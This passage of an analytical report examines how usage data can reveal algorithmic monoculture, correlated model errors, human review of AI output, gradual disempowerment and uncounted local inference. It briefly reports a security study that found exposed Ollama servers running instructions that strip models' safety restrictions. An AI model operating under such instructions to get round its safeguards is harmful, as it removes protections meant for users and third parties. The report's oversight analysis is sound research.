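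Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than critics have supposed, although some objections to it have merit. Raghavan also co-wrote the original proof. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no serious risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models, but leaves open whether this holds in other models.

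### When everyone fails the same person

Even if decisions are good on average, monoculture can be terrible for particular people. Bommasani and colleagues say that a person suffers systemic failure when every decision-maker gives them a bad outcome. They measure homogenisation as

observed rate of systemic failure / rate expected if failures were independent

A value of 1 means that people fail everywhere no more often than chance would produce. Suppose two models each wrongly reject 10 percent of applicants. If their errors are independent, both reject the same applicant 1 percent of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the rate is

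0.1² + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.064

or 6.4 percent, so homogenisation is also 6.4. Each model is exactly as accurate as before, and an auditor who tested them one at a time would not notice the difference.

The ratio can rise while fewer people are harmed. If each model improved until it wrongly rejected only 2 percent of applicants, but the correlation between their errors was now 0.9, homogenisation would be about 45, and 1.8 percent of applicants would be wrongly rejected by both.

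In Bommasani and colleagues' experiments, models trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often than expected. Sharing a foundation model, a general model that developers adapt for particular tasks, had mixed effects. Training only a small added layer made outcomes more alike than fine-tuning the whole model did. Two firms that build on the same model may therefore fail different people, so even a complete record of which base model each firm uses would not show whether they fail the same people.

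### Counting effective models

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each seller's market share and adding up the results. For four models with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, this gives

0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30

Dividing 1 by the index gives 3.3, the effective number of models. This means the market is as concentrated as one split equally among 3.3 models.

Now suppose that the first, second and fourth models derive from the same base model. Grouped together, they have 80 percent of the market:

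0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

That is only 1.5 effective models, although no customer has changed what they do. The lower figure is right if the three related models still behave alike, but 3.3 is closer if their developers changed them enough to behave differently.

### Model shares on OpenRouter

OpenRouter publishes unusually current model shares, though only for its own customers. Its *LLM Rankings*, with data through 7 December 2026, put DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 first, with 77.8 trillion tokens in a week. Another version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came second with 13 trillion, and GLM 5.3 Flash came third with 12.6 trillion.

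According to OpenRouter, the chart names only the nine most-used models and groups the rest as "Others", so the index can only be estimated as a rough range. If the platform's total was still the 210 trillion tokens that Yicai Global reported for the week ending 22 November, the top model had 37 percent of the traffic and the index was between 0.14 and 0.18, or 5.7 to 6.9 effective models. Counting the two DeepSeek versions as one model lowers the number of effective models to between 4.5 and 5.2.

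These shares are unstable. In late 2024, two DeepSeek models accounted for over half of the tokens processed by open-weight models on the platform. A year later, no single model had more than a quarter, and Aubakirova, Midha and their co-authors described the market as a "pluralistic mix". If the estimate above is right, one model now has over a third of all traffic, open-weight or not. Its volume also fell 28 percent in one week.

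Which companies lead also depends on whether usage is measured by spending or by tokens. Google's models overtook Anthropic's in spending on 30 November for the first time in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026). A week later, neither company had a model in the top three by tokens.

Usage is far more concentrated within individual accounts than across the platform. Borri and colleagues found that, on average, 79 percent of an account's tokens go to its top model. The average index within an account is 0.73, equivalent to about 1.4 effective models. Many of these accounts belong to people who tried the service for a day or two and had little reason to use a second model.

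Even for committed customers, this figure measures how much a customer relies on one model, which is closer to dependence than to monoculture. If ten hospitals each use a different model for everything, every account has an index of 1, but no two hospitals share a model. If all ten split their requests evenly among the same five models, each account's index is only 0.2, yet a flaw in any of the five would reach every hospital.

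Tokens are also a poor way to weight decisions. If a thousand landlords each have a model score one tenant, at 1,000 tokens per score, they use a million tokens in total, which is fewer than the 40-step bug fix described earlier used. To find monoculture among landlords, one would need to know how many use each model to choose tenants. OpenRouter's account records could in principle help, but a landlord who uses a screening company's software would not appear in them as a landlord.

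### Do different models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. It uses answers from two public leaderboards, one covering 71 models and the other 349. On the smaller leaderboard, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had guessed at random among the wrong answers. On the larger one, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for guessing.

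Some agreement above the rate expected from random guessing is unsurprising, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their errors than other pairs did, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One pair, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two, and a usage log would list them as different models from different companies.

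Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with real CVs. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a language model chosen at random from 20. With 20 firms, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked people at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 percent. Some of the applicants who got no interviews may have been unsuitable. When every firm used the same model and had one job to fill, applicants who found work tended to get jobs they liked better, because the favoured applicants had more offers to choose from.

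A panel of models that vote on an answer gives another way to see the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 pairs, and Kohli treated their majority view as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. The number of independent votes that the panel was worth is

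k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

where k is the number of models and r the average correlation. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel got 72.0 percent right, and its best member alone got 71.8.

Other work from 2026 points the same way, although the size of the effect depends on the task:

- *Forecasting.* In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. By Kohli's formula, the three are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. The typical correlation between human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.
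- *Question answering.* *Wavering Oracles* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.285 among seven models, worth 2.6 independent ones. The most common answer was right 88.6 percent of the time, while the best single model reached 95.3 percent.
- *Programming.* *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment with twelve models in which programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than independence would predict. A majority vote among five programs gained less than half of the reliability that independent errors would have allowed.

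Some of these models are well behind the current ones. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors. If that still holds, today's models may make fewer errors but share a larger proportion of them.

### Shared mistakes or hard questions?

Two models can both get a question wrong just because it is hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed data from the leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used, this time accounting for differences in difficulty between questions. Most of the excess agreement shrank, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

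However, the difficulty estimates come from the models' own answers. If every model learned the same false date for a battle, they would all miss the question, and the analysis would classify it as hard. When Jo and colleagues analyzed OpenAI's models alone, the models' errors seemed hardly correlated. The similarity reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models, which got some of the same questions right. Monoculture is therefore hardest to detect when all the models in the analysis make similar errors.

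An outside measure of difficulty avoids this circularity. Kohli used disagreement among the human labellers, which explained only 7 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters. A finer breakdown by difficulty raised this to 13.5 percent, and to around a third on at least one other dataset. But sentences that people find easy can be hard for every language model, so this measure doesn't fully separate the two explanations either.

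An applicant whom every model rejects is no better off if the cause was a difficult CV rather than a mistake the models share, but the cause affects the remedy. Adding a different kind of model could help with a shared mistake, but probably won't if the CV is hard for any reader.

### Similar answers to open-ended requests

Most of what people ask chatbots has no single right answer. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning. Among the 25 models they describe in detail, the average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means identical. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two of Alibaba's models both produced "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

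*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) points out that answers to the same request are bound to resemble each other. Even pairs of answers that expressed different ideas had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs exceeded 0.8, the threshold Jiang and colleagues had used as a sign of convergence. Answers in the original study exceeded it two to three times as often, so some similarity remains beyond this baseline.

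The critics' own data also show sameness. They asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5 percent of the answers compared it to a river. Neither study collected metaphors from people, so it is unclear whether human writers would have been much more original. Schaeffer and colleagues made the models' answers more varied just by changing the prompt. Two companies that use the same model with different instructions may therefore get different results, and a count of tokens by model would not show this either.

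Similar wording is weaker evidence of monoculture than shared errors are. Two banks' models might write nearly identical letters to customers but approve different loan applicants.

### Combining shares with errors

The concentration index and Kohli's formula are special cases of a single calculation. For every pair of models, multiply their two market shares by the correlation of their errors, then add up the results, counting each model's correlation with itself as 1. If all the different models have the same correlation r, this simplifies to

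combined index = C + (1 − C) × r

where C is the ordinary concentration index. With independent errors, the four models with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent still come to 3.3 effective models. With a correlation of 0.6, the combined index is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.6 = 0.72, or 1.4 effective models.

If OpenRouter has a concentration index of 0.16 and Kohli's correlation of 0.39 applies, the combined index is about 0.49, or 2 effective models. Spreading the traffic evenly over hundreds of models would raise the number of effective models only to about 2.6. Halving the correlation without changing market shares would raise it to 3.1. The correlation comes from one reading task, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a fragmented market is poor evidence against monoculture.

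A model's share also doesn't show how much variety it adds. In a forecasting study, *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), Grok 4 ranked third in accuracy but was the hardest model to replace in the best-performing combination, because its forecasts correlated weakly with those of the other models.

Usage data can measure exposure to a particular model. If researchers discovered that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 recommends any job applicant whose CV contains a certain phrase, OpenRouter could immediately report what share of its traffic went through that model and how many accounts had used it. Over the following weeks, it could also track whether customers switched to other models. Its records would not show whether those models had the same flaw, so someone would have to test them with the same CV. Researchers have already compared models this way on ordinary benchmark questions,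 and Kim and colleagues urge the organisations that run leaderboards to publish how often models fail together, as well as how often each one fails.

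## Can usage data show that human judgment is being displaced?

Monoculture does the most damage when people adopt a shared model's answers without checking them. Human judgment is displaced when a model's output settles a question that a person used to decide, and nobody properly reviews that output.

Delegation of work and displacement of judgment can occur separately. Suppose a head teacher has an agent collect and compare ten offers for school meals, then reads the comparison and picks a caterer. Another head teacher spends a week visiting kitchens, types his notes into a chatbot and signs with whichever company it recommends. The first head teacher probably used far more tokens, although she made the decision herself and the second let the model make it.

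A model does not displace human judgment when it makes a decision that no person would otherwise have made, such as choosing the layout of a dashboard that nobody would have built without it. In a 2025 study of its own staff, Anthropic reported that 27 percent of their work with Claude consisted of tasks they would not otherwise have done.

### Where the logs stop

Suppose a model recommends rejecting a loan application. One loan officer reads the file and agrees. A second clicks "confirm" without opening it, and a third reads it and approves the loan anyway. The provider's log is the same in all three cases, because it ends when the model returns its answer.

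The bank itself can count how often its staff overrule the model, but the count is hard to interpret. If they overrule 2 percent of recommendations, the model may be very accurate or the staff may not be paying attention. The bank would also need to know how often the model is wrong. If the model is wrong 5 percent of the time, staff miss three out of every five errors even if all their overrides are correct.

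Anthropic met the same limit when it tried to measure how skilfully people use AI. Only 11 of the 24 behaviours on its list are visible in conversations with Claude. The other 13, such as considering the consequences before sharing what Claude wrote, happen outside those conversations.

Conversations show some of what people do with an answer. In the Stanford study of Anthropic's data, people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it verbatim. This is evidence against widespread displacement. But over half of conversations involved consequential work, and the figures do not show whether the conversations that people did not direct were mostly consequential or mostly trivial.

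### Tokens are not weighted by stakes

A million loan decisions at 1,500 tokens each would use 1.5 billion tokens. *AI and Energy*, a personal blog post, describes one person's daily work with AI, including Claude Code, which used nearly two billion tokens in a month. A token total would give this user more weight than the million loan applicants. If China's banks handed over a million loan decisions to AI in one day, they would add 0.0003 percent to the country's reported 500 trillion tokens.

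Weighting use by its stakes would require knowing how many people a decision affects, how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) attempts something similar for agents. Claude rated the risk of 998,481 tool calls from the company's API on a scale of 1 to 10. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4, trading cryptocurrency for profit 2.2 and sending meeting reminders 1.7. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real or simulated, and it uses the scores only to compare actions.

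Only 0.8 percent of the calls appeared to take an irreversible action, such as sending an email to a customer. The share of tasks with an irreversible step could be much higher, because an agent may read dozens of files before it makes the one call that rejects an applicant. If a typical task took 40 calls, almost a third of tasks could include an irreversible action.

### How much a person can read

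Token counts can sometimes rule out full review, because people read slowly. Someone who reads 240 words a minute for eight hours takes in

240 × 480 / 0.75 = 153,600 tokens

Dividing a model's daily output per person by the most a person could read in a day gives a review ratio. If the ratio is above 1, people can't have read everything the model wrote for them, even if they did nothing else all day. A ratio below 1 means only that they had time to read it.

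Comparisons of token use with how much a person could read should count only output tokens, since agents reread so much of their own context. The engineer in Vartziotis and colleagues' study used about 99 million tokens a week, 129 times what a person could read in five working days. But less than 0.4 percent of those tokens were output, so the engineer could have read all the output in about two and a half days.

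When a model's decisions are short, its output token count understates how much a reviewer would have to read. If the model wrote 50 tokens for each of the million loans, one person could read its verdicts in 326 working days. But checking them would also require reading the applications. At 1,500 tokens per case, that would take one person 9,766 working days, or more than 40 people a year. If the bank had five reviewers, they could check at most about an eighth of the cases in a year.

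### Anthropic's study of its own staff

Wilmers and colleagues made a similar calculation for Anthropic's employees in October 2026, using a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, lists how long people in four groups would need to read what their agents write in a week:

| Group | Hours of reading | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
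| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

Even if engineers and researchers did nothing but read, they would get through less than a tenth of the output. For non-technical staff, the earlier figure of half a working week varies widely between teams.

The six-to-one ratio of agent hours to employee hours covers the whole company. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to one, according to 박's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. Agent hours include only sessions that employees started themselves, and the hours of agents running at the same time are added together. The researchers assumed that every employee works 40 hours a week. If employees worked 60, the company-wide ratio would be four to one.

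These agents still depended heavily on people. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that they spent about 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input. People may still answer carelessly, however. One engineer compared the agents to children who announce an unopened juice box as urgently as a bleeding finger. When every request sounds equally urgent, people may struggle to save their attention for the ones that need judgment.

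Some judgment seems to have moved from the work itself to the management of agents. The share of Anthropic employees' Claude sessions that went to "meta-work", such as reviewing plans for agents and building tools to monitor them, rose from 10 to 22 percent. Hiring managers also put more emphasis on judgment and autonomy. This suggests the company still expects people to make important decisions, although hiring criteria don't show who makes them in practice.

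If many mistakes were slipping through because nobody read the agents' code, Anthropic's programmers should have to remove that code more often than code written by people. The study compared agent-written and human-written code that the same employee had added to the same part of a program in the same month. Both were equally likely to be deleted or reversed. This is encouraging, but someone has to notice a mistake before removing it, and heavy use of agents may make that less likely. Outsiders also cannot check the result, because Anthropic published no raw data.

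### Summaries and automated checks

People rarely need to read everything a model writes. A lawyer can ask an agent to review a hundred contracts and give her a one-page summary, but the agent then decides which clauses she sees. If it leaves out an unusual penalty clause, she has no say in whether the company accepts the penalty, even if she reads the whole summary.

Automated tests let people check work without reading it. A programmer who writes tests for a tax calculator decides what the right answers are, and the computer compares each new version's output with those answers. If an agent writes both the calculator and the tests, the programmer has decided much less. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release. In other fields, checking an answer may take as much expertise as producing it.

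A second model can also review the first one's work, though both may make the same mistakes. The second model's comments also count as output, so they raise the review ratio. A company that adds automated checks could therefore appear to have less oversight.

Random sampling lets people review fewer decisions without relying on a model to choose which ones. If the bank's reviewers read 300 randomly chosen loan decisions out of the million and find no errors, they can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 1 percent. That could still mean thousands of wrong decisions. The bank's managers have used human judgment to decide whether to keep the model, but nobody has assessed the other 999,700 applicants.

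### Approving and interrupting agents

Claude Code's logs include part of the oversight that most logs lack. By default, the user must approve each action before Claude takes it, but users can switch to automatic approval. Anthropic's February 2026 study found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically about 20 percent of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. Interruptions also became more common with experience, rising from 5 percent of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9 percent among more experienced users. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

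Anthropic interprets the data to mean that experienced users stop checking every step but watch for problems and intervene. Experienced users interrupt more often, which supports this, but they may also give Claude harder tasks that need more correction. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in only 32 percent of interruptions. They also interrupted for other reasons, such as Claude being slow or having already given enough help. If the same share applies to experienced users, they correct Claude mid-task in about 3 percent of turns.

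Neither measure shows whether anyone used judgment in the remaining turns. A user who doesn't interrupt may be following every step or may be away from the screen. Manual approval doesn't prove judgment either, since someone can press "yes" 50 times without looking. Products could detect some of these cases by timing approvals. For example, a 3,000-word report takes 12.5 minutes to read at 240 words a minute, so someone who accepts it after 20 seconds has not read it.

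On Anthropic's API, 73 percent of tool calls appeared to involve a human in some way. The share was 87 percent for the simplest tasks and 67 percent for the most complex. Anthropic considers such figures an upper bound because Claude, which classified the calls, sometimes labeled calls as involving a human when they did not. But the company cannot see whether a customer's staff review the results afterwards, so someone may have reviewed some of the calls that appeared unsupervised.

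### Conversations about what to think or do

Chat logs come closest to recording displaced judgment when users ask a model to decide for them and then return to say what happened. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own or their actions conflict with their values.

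One Claude model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for their potential to cause each of these problems. For example, a user who repeatedly asks Claude to script messages to a romantic partner and sends them unchanged is handing over personal decisions.

The most common severe problem was the potential to distort someone's view of reality, which occurred in 0.076 percent of conversations. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations. Severe potential to distort value judgments and severe potential to distort actions were rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000.

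The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had occurred. In 0.048 percent of conversations, or about 720 in the sample, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. In 0.018 percent, or about 270, they had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they later regretted. These figures are probably too low, because the study examined each conversation separately, and people who regret a decision may never tell the chatbot.

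Moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems appeared in about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 percent of those on software development, which made up about 40 percent of all conversations. A rise in coding could therefore greatly increase token volume with little effect on how often people let Claude make personal decisions for them.

The ratings are approximate. Over 95 percent were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". The study also measures something narrower than displacement. It would not count someone as harmed if they let Claude choose between two job offers and never regretted it, even though Claude's judgment replaced their own. The consumer sample leaves out most decisions that companies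 make about other people, such as whom to hire.

User satisfaction would be a poor warning sign. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of positive ratings than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Ratings were lower than average when users had acted against their values, probably because many already regretted it.

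### Do people who delegate lose skills?

People need some skill to review a model's work, so if they lose that skill, delegating tasks could end up displacing their own judgment. In Anthropic's survey of Claude users, 68 percent felt they learned more with AI. Respondents who handed over more whole tasks were about as likely to report this as everyone else.

This is weak evidence that they kept their skills. A translator might learn a lot about managing agents while becoming slower at translating, and still answer the question truthfully. She also might not notice the decline until she had to work without a model. Anthropic acknowledges that the survey does not rule out skill loss. A better test would be to have people do the same task without AI at the beginning and end of a year, and compare heavy delegators with others.

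### Gradual disempowerment

Individual losses of judgment could add up to a loss of influence for people in general. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that this could happen without a sudden breakthrough or a hostile AI. In its scenario, AI gradually outcompetes people at work and in producing culture, so institutions need people less and people lose the means to steer them. For example, a newspaper that depends on reporters has to listen when they object to its coverage, but it can ignore them once AI agents write most of its articles. This could happen even if each replacement works as intended and gives readers cheaper news.

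Sharma and colleagues suggest an earlier stage in which people compete with teams of humans and AI. These teams could win by working faster, even if their output reflects human values less well. Researchers could look for this by giving the same cases to people with and without AI and comparing their decisions. Usage logs don't allow this comparison because they contain only the decisions people make with AI.

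By this argument, indicators outside the usage logs are also relevant, such as the share of national income that goes to workers or the number of major company decisions that people can still overturn. Token volume is a poor substitute for these because it would rise whether AI weakened people's influence or helped them exercise it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose influence. That assumption may not hold, because mass unemployment could lead to unrest or strict new laws, and either might stop that progress.

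People can also hand over decisions without losing power. Shareholders leave nearly all of a company's decisions to managers but keep control because they can dismiss the managers. For Kulveit and colleagues' scenario to happen, something must stop people from taking decisions back. Competition might stop them if every company that went back to human decisions lost business to those that didn't.

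The scenario is also hard to test because it predicts no obvious failure along the way. Its supporters could make it easier to test by saying in advance what evidence would count against it, such as ten years of fast-growing AI use in which workers' share of income held steady.

Usage data could help show whether people are making a smaller share of decisions over time. Anthropic has used a classifier to estimate that people make about 70 percent of planning decisions in Claude Code. If the same classifier produced an estimate of 40 percent in a few years, on similar projects, that would be good evidence that Claude was making decisions that users had previously made. Researchers would have to test those users without Claude to learn whether they could still make the decisions themselves.

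## Models run on private machines and devices

When people run a model on their own device or servers (local inference), no provider logs the requests or counts the tokens. The more local inference there is, the weaker the assumption that recorded traffic represents all traffic.

### Inference that nobody counts

Some models come built into phones, browsers and laptops. A phone might summarise a message with a model stored on the device, and its owner may not realise a model was involved. If the phone sends harder requests to the manufacturer's servers, only those requests appear in the manufacturer's server count.

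Hobbyists and professionals download open-weight models and run them with programs such as Ollama and LM Studio. Companies and government agencies download and run them on servers that many employees share.

A customer can also rent chips from a cloud company and install a model on them. The cloud company bills for machine hours and does not see tokens. Matsuoka cites a study in which a million output tokens cost from $0.21 to $15.25 on identical chips, depending on how busy the chips were. At a fixed hourly price, the chips in the cheapest case must have produced about 73 times as many tokens per hour as those in the most expensive case. Machine hours alone are therefore a very poor measure of token volume.

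When a hosting company runs an open-weight model for its customers, however, it counts the tokens, even if it never publishes the count. This is how open-weight models can make up most of OpenRouter's traffic.

### What local models can do

In *Intelligence per Watt* (2025), Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues tested more than 20 local models on about a million single questions, including real ChatGPT prompts and problems in science and mathematics. On the ChatGPT prompts, a model succeeded if an AI judge rated its answer at least as good as that of a much larger open-weight model. On the other questions, its answer had to match the known one. The best local model of 2023 succeeded on 23.2 percent of the questions, and the best of 2025 on 71.3 percent.

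The paper's headline figure of 88.7 percent is less useful because it counts a question as answered if any of the models got it right. On one of the tests, which offers ten options per question, at least one of 20 models guessing at random would be right 88 percent of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). To match the headline figure, a user would also need to know in advance which model to ask for each question.

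OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B scored 71.3 percent on an Apple computer with 128 gigabytes of memory, but even that score is out of reach for most personal machines. On an iPhone 16 Pro, a compressed model with 4 billion parameters got 38 percent of a smaller set of questions right and took 37 seconds per answer. Technical subjects were the hardest, and in architecture and engineering, even the best choice among all the local models succeeded only about 60 percent of the time.

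Agents can also run locally, but slowly. In a small additional test, the open-weight model MiniMax-M2.5 completed 37.5 percent of 80 command-line tasks on the Apple computer and 39.7 percent on eight data-centre chips. The Apple computer took about 11 times as long.

Open-weight models have improved since then. Matsuoka wrote in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 matched or beat leading closed models on tests of long coding and agent tasks, and that heavy compression could fit it on a workstation. But at four bits each, the model's 744 billion parameters take up 372 gigabytes, nearly three times the memory of the Apple computer in the earlier tests. Few people own a machine with that much memory, although many companies could afford one.

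### Why people run models themselves

Privacy is the most obvious reason to run a model privately. A psychiatrist may want help with session notes without sending them to another company. Matsuoka cites reports that Japanese companies use AI much less than American ones, largely because they fear that US providers will exploit their data. If so, some of them may start with open-weight models on their own servers, and American providers' counts would never include that usage.

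Running models locally can also be cheaper, but mainly for people who already own the hardware or use it heavily. A company that buys a server and uses it for an hour a day may pay more per token than it would pay a hosting provider. On a ship or in a mine, people may run models locally simply because they have no reliable internet connection.

Some users also run models privately to avoid a provider's rules. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a study of Ollama servers exposed to the internet, found at least 201 with standard instructions that removed the model's safety restrictions. That is about 0.1 percent of those studied, but the researchers could see only some of the instructions. When a model runs on a private machine, no provider can detect abuse and close the user's account.

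### Downloads

Most attempts to measure the use of open-weight models start with Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) counted 2.04 billion downloads of about 1,500 language models there by March 2026, six times as many as a year earlier. They also give a total of over 3 billion for roughly the same period, perhaps calculated before they removed unexplained spikes in downloads.

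Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, counted 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. Their total is similar to Lambert and Brand's, although it covers 851,000 models of every kind. This is partly because downloads grew quickly after August 2025, and partly because Lambert and Brand count every request for a model's files, while Longpre and colleagues count at most one download per user per day.

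Automated downloads inflate both totals. For example, the automatic tests for vLLM, a program for running models, download a small, outdated model called OPT-125M every time they run. To reduce this problem, Longpre and colleagues base some results only on downloads within a year of a model's creation. This limit also excludes some real use, such as a factory installing a two-year-old model because it works well.

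Downloads can also greatly understate use. A tax office might download a model once and make it available to 20,000 employees. Lambert and Brand add that cloud companies may keep their own copies and that other websites, such as China's ModelScope, also distribute models.

Most downloads are not of chatbots. Text-generation models made up only 20.3 percent of the 2025 downloads in Longpre and colleagues' detailed sample. Many of the other models sort text or images, or convert them into numbers for search. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's own analysis, reports that models with under a billion parameters account for 83 percent of all-time downloads. It also reports that coding agents have started to generate traffic on the site, which could raise downloads without more people choosing to run a model.

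Who packaged a model is a better sign of private use. For models created between August 2024 and August 2025, 16.4 percent of downloads were of versions packaged by a group linked to LM Studio, which runs models on personal computers. Those copies probably ended up on private machines, but the figure does not show whether anyone used them more than once.

### Scans for exposed servers

SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company, and the internet-scanning company Censys searched for Ollama servers that anyone could reach. Over 293 days, mostly in 2025, they found 175,108 in 130 countries. China had the largest share, just over 30 percent, according to The Hacker News (2026).

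By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, so a scan misses everyone who keeps that setting. Nobody knows what proportion of installations are exposed, so 175,000 exposed servers could imply 1.75 million installations, if one in ten is exposed, or 175 million, if one in a thousand is.

Even the number of exposed servers is uncertain. SentinelLABS's scans found 36 percent of them only once, while a core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the sightings. A home computer whose internet address changes may also be counted more than once. AI Productivity's *25,000 Ollama Servers Left Open to the Internet, 30% in the EU* (2026) reports a 22-fold increase, from 1,139 servers found by Cisco Talos in September 2025 to about 25,000 found by a researcher in April 2026. SentinelLABS's core was already about that large in 2025, so most of the apparent growth probably comes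 from different scanning methods.

A scan also can't count the tokens a server processes. It can list the models on the server and sometimes detect that one is running, but a server that answers one question a week looks much like one that answers thousands.

Scans are more useful for checking whether hosted traffic resembles private use, and in 2025 it did not. Llama was the most common model family on the exposed servers by all three of SentinelLABS's measures: servers, sightings and days online. But Lambert and Brand found that Meta, which makes Llama, had no share of the open-weight tokens in their OpenRouter data by August 2025, down from 37.4 percent in January. Those data covered only each month's ten most-used open-weight models, and SentinelLABS's "Llama" label may include other companies' models built on Llama. Even so, an estimate of private use based on the OpenRouter data would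 have missed Llama, the most common family.

### Device sales, telemetry and surveys

Sales of chips and devices limit how much local inference is possible, but they are a poor measure of how much takes place. Someone may buy a powerful graphics card to play games, or a phone with an AI chip to replace a broken one.

Telemetry, meaning usage reports that software sends to its maker, could count tokens directly. A phone manufacturer could add up the tokens from each built-in feature without collecting any text. But people who run models locally for privacy are likely to turn these reports off, and machines without an internet connection cannot send them. The total would therefore leave out some of the most sensitive uses.

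Surveys can reach these users if the right person answers. An IT manager knows whether a company's model runs in its own building, but an employee who clicks "summarise" may not. According to Hugging Face (2026), over 30 percent of Fortune 500 companies have verified accounts on its website. This suggests widespread interest in open-weight models, but a company can have an account without running a model.

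### How large could the missing volume be?

Without a reliable count, a rough calculation can at least show which assumptions matter. Suppose that ten million personal machines each write 30 tokens a second for an hour a day:

10,000,000 × 30 × 3,600 ≈ 1.1 trillion output tokens a day

The speed is reasonable. To write each token, a machine must read the model's active parameters from memory, so its maximum speed is roughly

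tokens per second = memory speed / size of the active parameters

The iPhone in Saad-Falcon and colleagues' tests reads 60 gigabytes a second from memory. A model with 4 billion parameters takes up 2 gigabytes at four bits each, and the phone must read all of it to generate each token, so it can generate at most 30 tokens a second. The Apple computer reads 546 gigabytes a second and could generate up to 78 tokens a second with a 14-billion-parameter model, also at four bits each. Estimating total tokens from these speeds also requires the number of machines and their hours of use, which are guesses.

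Google's models processed about 107 trillion tokens a day in May 2026. The table compares that total with several versions of the estimate:

| Scenario | Machines | Output tokens per second, each | Time per day | Output tokens per day | Compared with Google's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light use | 10 million | 10 | 15 minutes | 0.09 trillion | 0.08% |
| Starting estimate | 10 million | 30 | 1 hour | 1.1 trillion | 1% |
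| More machines | 100 million | 30 | 1 hour | 10.8 trillion | 10% |
| Agents that never stop | 10 million | 30 | 24 hours | 25.9 trillion | 24% |
| Shared company servers | 100,000 | 2,000 | 12 hours | 8.6 trillion | 8% |

In the starting estimate, the 100,000 servers in the last row generate eight times as many tokens as ten million personal machines. A shared server uses its chips far more efficiently because it can process many people's requests at once. In one of Saad-Falcon and colleagues' tests, a data-centre chip that handled 64 requests together processed about 41 times as many as when it handled them one at a time. The largest uncounted volume may therefore be on company and government servers and rented chips rather than on hobbyists' laptops.

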